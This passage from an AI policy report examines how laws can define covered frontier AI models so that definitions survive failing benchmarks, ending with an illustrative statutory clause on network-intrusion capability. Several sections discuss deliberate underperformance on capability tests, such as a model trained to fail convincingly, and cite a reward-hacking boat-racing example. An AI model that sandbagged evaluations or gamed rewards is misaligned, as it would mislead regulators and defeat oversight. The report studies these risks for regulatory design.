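A duty to give reasons does not prevent an inadequately justified change. The 1997 law required the President to address the foreign availability of faster computers, all their potential military uses and the effect of those uses on national security. GAO found that the two justifications from 2000 covered only selected military uses and did not explain how specific uses would affect national security. It also found the justifications incomplete for the 190,000 MTOPS threshold (GAO, 2002) and for the move to the new formula (*President's Justification of the High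 Performance Computer Control Threshold*, 2006). All of these changes went ahead. Under the AI Act, by contrast, either the European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act if the Commission's reasons do not persuade it.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, to develop a capability-based definition with the private sector and a process for updating it. OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would also strengthen the center, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes the proposal for leaving the threshold definitions and measurement methods underspecified. An agency with good testers could replace a saturated benchmark much sooner than a legislature could. But it would depend on developers for access to unreleased models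 and for much of its knowledge about them, and those developers would gain or lose from the score it chose. If the agency published the test results behind each proposed change, outside researchers could check whether it had followed the evidence or the companies' preferences.

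## Wording that survives a change of evaluation method

Even a fast procedure for changing a threshold takes months, so it is important that as much of a definition as possible still works when its test fails. Drafters have used or proposed several techniques for this.

### Rules that drift from their purpose

Most legal rules use a proxy, something easy to observe that stands in for what the legislature cares about. A 55 mph speed limit stands in for safe driving. It catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but police can enforce it far more easily than an order to drive safely.

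*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, examines what happens when a proxy fails to serve its purpose. The paper takes the word "misspecification" from AI research. In a 2016 example, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points instead of for winning. The program learned to steer in tight circles and hit the same bonuses repeatedly, which scored more points than finishing the race.

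Laws can fail in the same way. In 1992, Congress put a royalty on home equipment for copying digital music, expecting digital tape recorders to become common. Its definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player that copied songs from a hard drive, an appeals court held that the law did not apply. The law had become underinclusive, meaning that it did not cover what it was meant to cover. Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011, when it defined autonomous vehicles so broadly that the definition included new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

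In other cases somebody exploits the gap. A 1967 treaty banned nuclear weapons "in orbit", and the Soviet Union got around this with missiles that would leave their orbital path before completing a full circle. After the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips in 2022, Nvidia modified its A100 and H100 chips to comply with the limits and sold the new versions in China. Goodhart's law describes this pattern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A developer could respond to a legal cut-off as Nvidia did, by training a model to score just below it.

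The paper recommends using fewer proxies, stating the rule's purpose in its text, reviewing regularly whether the rule still serves that purpose, and updating it quickly. It acknowledges that agencies often treat periodic reviews as a formality and that there is little empirical evidence on whether purpose clauses work.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that replacing each saturated benchmark with a harder one treats every failure as an isolated technical problem. It calls for oversight systems that can detect when their own instruments are losing accuracy. For a capability threshold, an agency could check each year whether models that pass the test also show the capability in trials and in real use.

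Dickinson (2026) rejects the whole effort in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that laws written for a new technology entrench established companies and replace long-standing legal principles with "bespoke but brittle rules". The music royalty law fits his description well. But general principles such as negligence mostly apply after somebody has been harmed, so they are poorly suited to risks that could kill many people in one incident.

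### A general standard with details in regulation

A statute can describe a capability in general terms and leave the tests, scores and settings to a regulation. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* suggests this division because agencies can revise detailed criteria more easily than legislatures can. Executive Order 14110 left the Department of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting, and the AI Act leaves the choice of benchmarks open.

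If a statute lets an agency choose the benchmark by regulation, the agency can replace a benchmark that fails, and the statute doesn't have to change. But the agency may never issue the regulation, as providers under the AI Act have found. A fallback definition in the statute, like the one in the final text of California's SB 1047, applies if no regulation is issued.

A general standard with no regulation behind it never goes out of date, but it gives companies little guidance. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed threshold for parameters or compute, and the boundary changes with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment. That definition suits a research report, but a company could not use it to work out whether it had to file a risk assessment.

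When a law is vague about whom it covers, companies can also more easily decide that it does not apply to them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that a policy may have little effect if the regulated company alone determines whether it is covered. The report therefore includes external verifiability among the qualities of a good threshold, and notes that outsiders can sometimes reproduce an evaluation result more easily than they can check a company's training compute.

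### A comparison with the current best models

A relative definition compares a model with the most advanced ones instead of setting a score. According to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026), the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, much like the AI Act, covered models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Two more recent definitions add a time period, which makes the comparison easier to apply.

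The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that leading AI companies set up in 2023 and fund through membership fees. In *Our mission*, it defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all other models that have been "widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) covers any general-purpose model or system that is "no more than a year behind" the best, judged by its results on a wide range of benchmarks. Because it covers systems, the comparison includes the software around a model.

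Suppose the best widely deployed model scored 60 on some index a year ago and the best today scores 80. A new model that scores 65 is a frontier model under both definitions, even though it is 15 points behind the leader. A model that scores exactly 60 meets Brundage and colleagues' definition but not the Forum's, which requires it to score higher than the old leader.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a slowdown in progress would leave very few systems in their class, and that faster progress would have the opposite effect. If today's best score were 62 instead of 80, a model would have to be within two points of the leader to qualify. The class may not stay small, however, because slower companies could catch up. If progress stopped and ten companies reached 62, all ten would remain in Brundage and colleagues' class indefinitely. The Forum's class would be empty a year later, because none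 of the ten would outperform the others.

The Forum wrote its definition to decide which companies may join, and made it broad so that more of them could contribute. A company that wants to join has a reason to report its best scores, but if a law used the same definition to impose duties, a company near the threshold would have a reason to report lower ones. A legislature that copied the definition would therefore have to set rules on who runs the tests, which a membership organization doesn't need.

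Both definitions also concern general ability. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained on specialized data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall. They suggest adding separate thresholds for particular risks, so that a model would qualify by meeting any one of them.

### A fixed reference model

The law can instead name one existing model and cover every model that performs at least as well, as Hobbhahn and colleagues propose. This threshold is easier to keep using after a benchmark changes than a fixed score is, because testers can run both the reference model and the new model on the replacement. Hobbhahn and colleagues also cite research in which models kept much the same ranking across benchmarks. If that holds generally, a comparison between two models should depend less on the choice of test than either model's score does.

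Developers already use comparisons of this kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an already evaluated model, and using the result to infer the new model's relative risk.

The technique depends on the reference model remaining available. A company can withdraw a model or change it without notice, and then nobody can run the original on a new test. A legislature could choose a model whose weights are public, or require the developer to deposit a copy with the regulator. It would also have to specify the reference model's tools and settings, since better ones could raise the model's score, and therefore the threshold, years after the law passed.

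Drafters must also decide whether the reference should ever change. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes the same choice for companies' risk thresholds. A static baseline sets a consistent, clear standard but could handicap development, depending on what other developers do. The alternative is to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

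*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that companies measure marginal risk against different baselines, including human performance, earlier states of the world, their own previous model and competitors' models. European transport regulation has a stricter rule that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. If AI developers may add a little risk with each release, the increases compound. After ten releases, each 5 percent riskier than the one before, the last is about 63 percent riskier than the starting point, although no single increase looks alarming. A fixed baseline prevents this, but a threshold tied to it covers more models as the technology improves.

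### Compute first, then evaluation

In a two-step definition, training compute determines which models a developer must test, and the test results determine which of those models bring further duties. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute thresholds, if lawmakers use them at all, may work best as an initial filter. *Beyond Training* (2026) similarly calls them a useful pre-screen that cannot govern what happens after training.

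The weakness of a filter is that a model below it never reaches the second step. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate how far several techniques can lower the compute that a given capability requires:

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | A measurable gain of about 2 percent once it exceeds 14.4 percent of the original training compute | Count fine-tuning above 15 percent |
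| Reusing a model, for example by distillation | Saves up to about 10 times | Allow for the saving when calculating the total |
| Expanding a smaller model into a larger one | Saves 20 to 76 percent | Allow for the saving |
| Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute than is optimal when the model answers | Saves about 100 times in training | Take this compute into account |

The last row implies that a model trained with 10^24 operations might match one trained at a filter of 10^26 if its users paid for enough computation per answer. The state laws and the AI Act already count fine-tuning. The other corrections are harder to write into law because the savings vary by case and, as Pistillo and Villalobos note, the experiments behind the estimates were not designed to measure them.

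A simpler remedy is to set the filter low. A filter at 10^24 would catch the model in that example. It would also catch many harmless models, but their developers would only have to run a test and report the score. The cheaper and more automatic the test, the lower a legislature can reasonably set the filter.

### Models that nobody yet understands

*Legal Considerations* describes a definition based on what regulators know instead of what a model can do. Its example is the Toxic Substances Control Act, the American law on industrial chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of substances that companies make or have made in the United States. Any substance missing from the list is "new", and a company needs a license to manufacture it. The list includes dangerous chemicals because its purpose is to separate familiar substances from unfamiliar ones.

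An AI law could treat every sufficiently large model as a frontier model until officials had studied it and added it to a list of models they understood. New models would enter the class and understood ones would leave it, without the law setting a fixed score. This would give developers a useful incentive, because they would have to help officials understand a model to get it out of the class, whereas under a capability threshold they only have to produce a low score.

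The comparison with chemicals fails because a chemical has a fixed structure that an official can look up, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks. The law would have to state how large a change makes a model new again. Somebody would also have to decide when officials know enough about a model to stop classifying it as new. *Legal Considerations* expects a regulator to need either a proxy for unknown capabilities or a set procedure for classifying models. An understaffed agency could leave well-understood models classified as new for years because nobody had reviewed them.

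A model can also be well understood but unsafe. A listed model that reliably helps people attack hospitals would still need regulation, so this definition can only supplement one based on capability.

### A named test with approved equivalents

A law can name one test and let an official approve others that give matching results. The Environmental Protection Agency measures air quality this way. Its reference method for fine particles is to draw air through a filter for 24 hours and then weigh the filter in a laboratory. A manufacturer with a different instrument, such as one that reports every hour, can apply to have it designated an equivalent method by running it beside the reference method and showing that the results agree within a set margin. The agency can therefore approve better instruments without changing the legal limit on pollution.

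Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend that any policy based on their method should let better assessment techniques replace the evaluations, but they do not propose a way to test whether a replacement is equivalent. One option would be to run the old and new benchmarks on the same 20 models and approve the new one if some cut-off on it puts every model on the same side as the old cut-off did.

That still leaves some discretion. Suppose the old cut-off is 60, and the two models closest to it scored 58 and 63. On the new benchmark they score 31 and 37. Any cut-off from 32 to 37 classifies all 20 models correctly, but a later model that scores 35 would be in the class if the cut-off were 34 but not if it were 36. The regulation should therefore specify in advance how to choose the cut-off, such as by taking the midpoint between the two scores. The agency also needs access to older models that scored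 near the old cut-off, which their developers may have withdrawn.

Air instruments have an advantage over AI benchmarks because they measure the same air. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and that limit means the same thing when a laboratory buys a better instrument. Benchmark scores have no shared unit like parts per million. Two hacking benchmarks set different tasks, so their agreement on 20 existing models is only moderate evidence that they will agree on a model trained in a new way.

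### Five ways a test can fail

The table compares the techniques when the test behind a definition runs into trouble.

| Technique | Benchmark saturates | Benchmark is faulty | New harness raises scores | Two valid tests conflict | Developer underperforms on purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General standard, details in regulation | Statute holds; agency may need a new test | Statute holds; agency corrects the test | Depends on the settings in the regulation | Agency or court weighs both | Other evidence can still count |
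| Relative to the best models | Leaders tie, and small errors decide who qualifies | Errors can change the ranking | Distorts the comparison unless testers rerun older models | Model can be in on one test and out on the other | Low score can take the model out |
| Fixed reference model | Little effect if the reference scores well below the maximum | Testers rerun both models on a corrected test | Testers rerun the reference with the same harness | No answer without a further rule | Low score can take the model out |
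| Compute, then evaluation | Filter holds; second step may need a new test | Filter holds; second step needs correction | Small models below the filter may become dangerous unnoticed | Filter gives no answer | Developer must test but can still score low |
| Not yet understood | Model stays in until officials learn more by other means | Officials may have listed models too early | The surprise is a reason to remove a model from the list | The conflict is a reason to keep the model in | Officials may list a model they have misjudged |
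| Named test with equivalents | Little effect if the cut-off is well below the maximum | Equivalents may share the fault | No effect, even if the danger has grown | Named test can take priority | Score stands unless other evidence counts |

Deliberate underperformance is the most difficult event, and the definitions that cope best with it let officials look beyond the score.

A statute can also combine these techniques by describing the capability in general words, using a named test to decide who has to prove what, and keeping a compute threshold as both a filter and a fallback.

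### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration written for this report and does not come from any law or bill. The "Network Intrusion Test" is invented, and "the Agency" stands for whichever regulator the legislature chooses.

1. A model is covered if, with its safeguards switched off, it can break into a defended computer network and reach a chosen file without human direction.
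2. The test for this capability is version 3 of the Network Intrusion Test, which has 200 scenarios. The tester must use the tools, time limit, computing budget and number of runs in the Schedule. The pass mark is 50 percent. A developer must run the test on every model that it trains with more than 10^25 operations or on the outputs of a covered model.
3. The Agency and the courts may also consider approved equivalent tests, controlled trials and records of real use. A refusal, an interrupted run or an attempt to cheat is not evidence that a model lacks the capability.
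4. If results from the test and an approved equivalent conflict, the result that indicates the capability prevails, unless the developer proves that an error caused it.
5. If the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for a model's score is at or above the pass mark, the developer must prove that the model lacks the capability. Otherwise, the Agency must prove that the model has it.
6. The Agency may approve a test as equivalent if it puts at least 20 models on the same side of the pass mark as the original test. It may delete faulty scenarios from either test and recalculate the scores.
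7. The test lapses after three years unless the Agency renews it, or earlier if the Agency finds that it no longer measures the capability. An approved equivalent then takes its place. If there is none, the developer of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations must prove that the model lacks the capability.
8. A covered model remains covered until its developer proves that it lacks the capability. New evidence or a new test can bring in an existing model only 90 days after the Agency notifies the developer, and creates no liability for earlier conduct.

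The rule on the burden of proof makes the law stricter than the 50 percent pass mark suggests for models that score just below it. If the 200 scenarios are independent, a score of 46 percent has a confidence interval of about 39 to 53 percent. Because that interval includes 50 percent, the developer has to prove its case. The burden moves to the Agency only if the model scores about 43 percent or less. At 46 percent, the developer would need around 600 scenarios to show with the same confidence that the model is below 50. Developers near the pass mark therefore have a reason to support larger and more precise tests, whereas a rule that resolved doubt in their favor would give them a reason to prefer imprecise ones.

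### The clause under the same five events

If the best models reach 97 percent, they are all covered and the clause needs no change. But if they reached that score by training on the questions, the Agency could find that the test no longer measured the capability and switch to an equivalent one.

Suppose an audit finds that 30 of the 200 scenarios are impossible to solve. A model that solved 80 scenarios had scored 40 percent, so the Agency had to prove it was dangerous. After the Agency deletes the faulty scenarios, the score rises to 80 out of 170, or 47 percent. The upper end of its interval is now about 55 percent, so the burden of proof moves to the developer. The developer gets 90 days' notice and owes nothing for the period when everyone relied on the faulty score.

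A new harness might raise a model's score from 42 to 71 percent. The official score would still be 42 percent, because the Schedule fixes the tools and the computing budget. But the law covers models with a capability, so the Agency can use the higher score as evidence that the model has it. The developer can respond that the harness, rather than the model, performs much of the task, or that it costs more than any attacker would pay. It is sensible for a court to consider these arguments, but it could not do so if the law covered models by official score alone.

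If a model scores 40 percent on the named test and 58 percent on an approved equivalent with the same pass mark, the clause covers it unless the developer can show what went wrong with the second result. Because one passing result is enough, each further equivalent the Agency approves increases the chance of covering a harmless model by mistake, so the Agency should approve only a few.

The clause handles crude underperformance better than skilled underperformance. A developer gains nothing by training its model to refuse the test or by cutting runs short, because neither counts as evidence of inability. But if it trains the model to attempt every scenario and fail convincingly, the model might score 20 percent, and the Agency would have to prove that the score was misleading. A successful attack on a real company would prove it. Before such an attack, most of the useful evidence would be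 in the developer's own records, which the clause gives the Agency no power to demand. The Agency would therefore need a separate power of inspection.

### Problems the clause leaves open

Nobody has shown that solving half of 200 simulated scenarios is the point at which a model becomes dangerous to real networks. The legislature or the Agency would have to choose the pass mark, and precise rules about confidence intervals do not make that choice more scientific. Trials on copies of real company networks could help, but the companies whose networks would make the most realistic tests have good reasons not to share them.

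The clause also covers only one capability. A legislature could write similar clauses for biological weapons and loss of control, but tests in those fields are less mature, and no clause would cover a danger that nobody has thought of. For very large training runs, a list of models that officials do not yet understand would be a reasonable supplement to these clauses.

If the test lapses and no equivalent exists, the fallback has the same weaknesses as a compute threshold. A distilled model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be very capable of carrying out attacks, and the Agency would have to prove this without an official test. Developers of large but harmless models would have to prove that their models lack this capability. The longer the Agency took to adopt a new test, the more the law would resemble the compute thresholds it was supposed to improve on.

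The word "defended" will change meaning as companies improve their security. A model that could break into a typical network in 2027 may fail against the networks of 2032 but still succeed on a test whose scenarios date from 2027. Its developer could argue that the model no longer has the capability described in the law. The Agency could answer that many hospitals and town councils still run old systems. The legislature could settle the point by tying "defended" to a dated security standard, but somebody would then have to keep that standard current.
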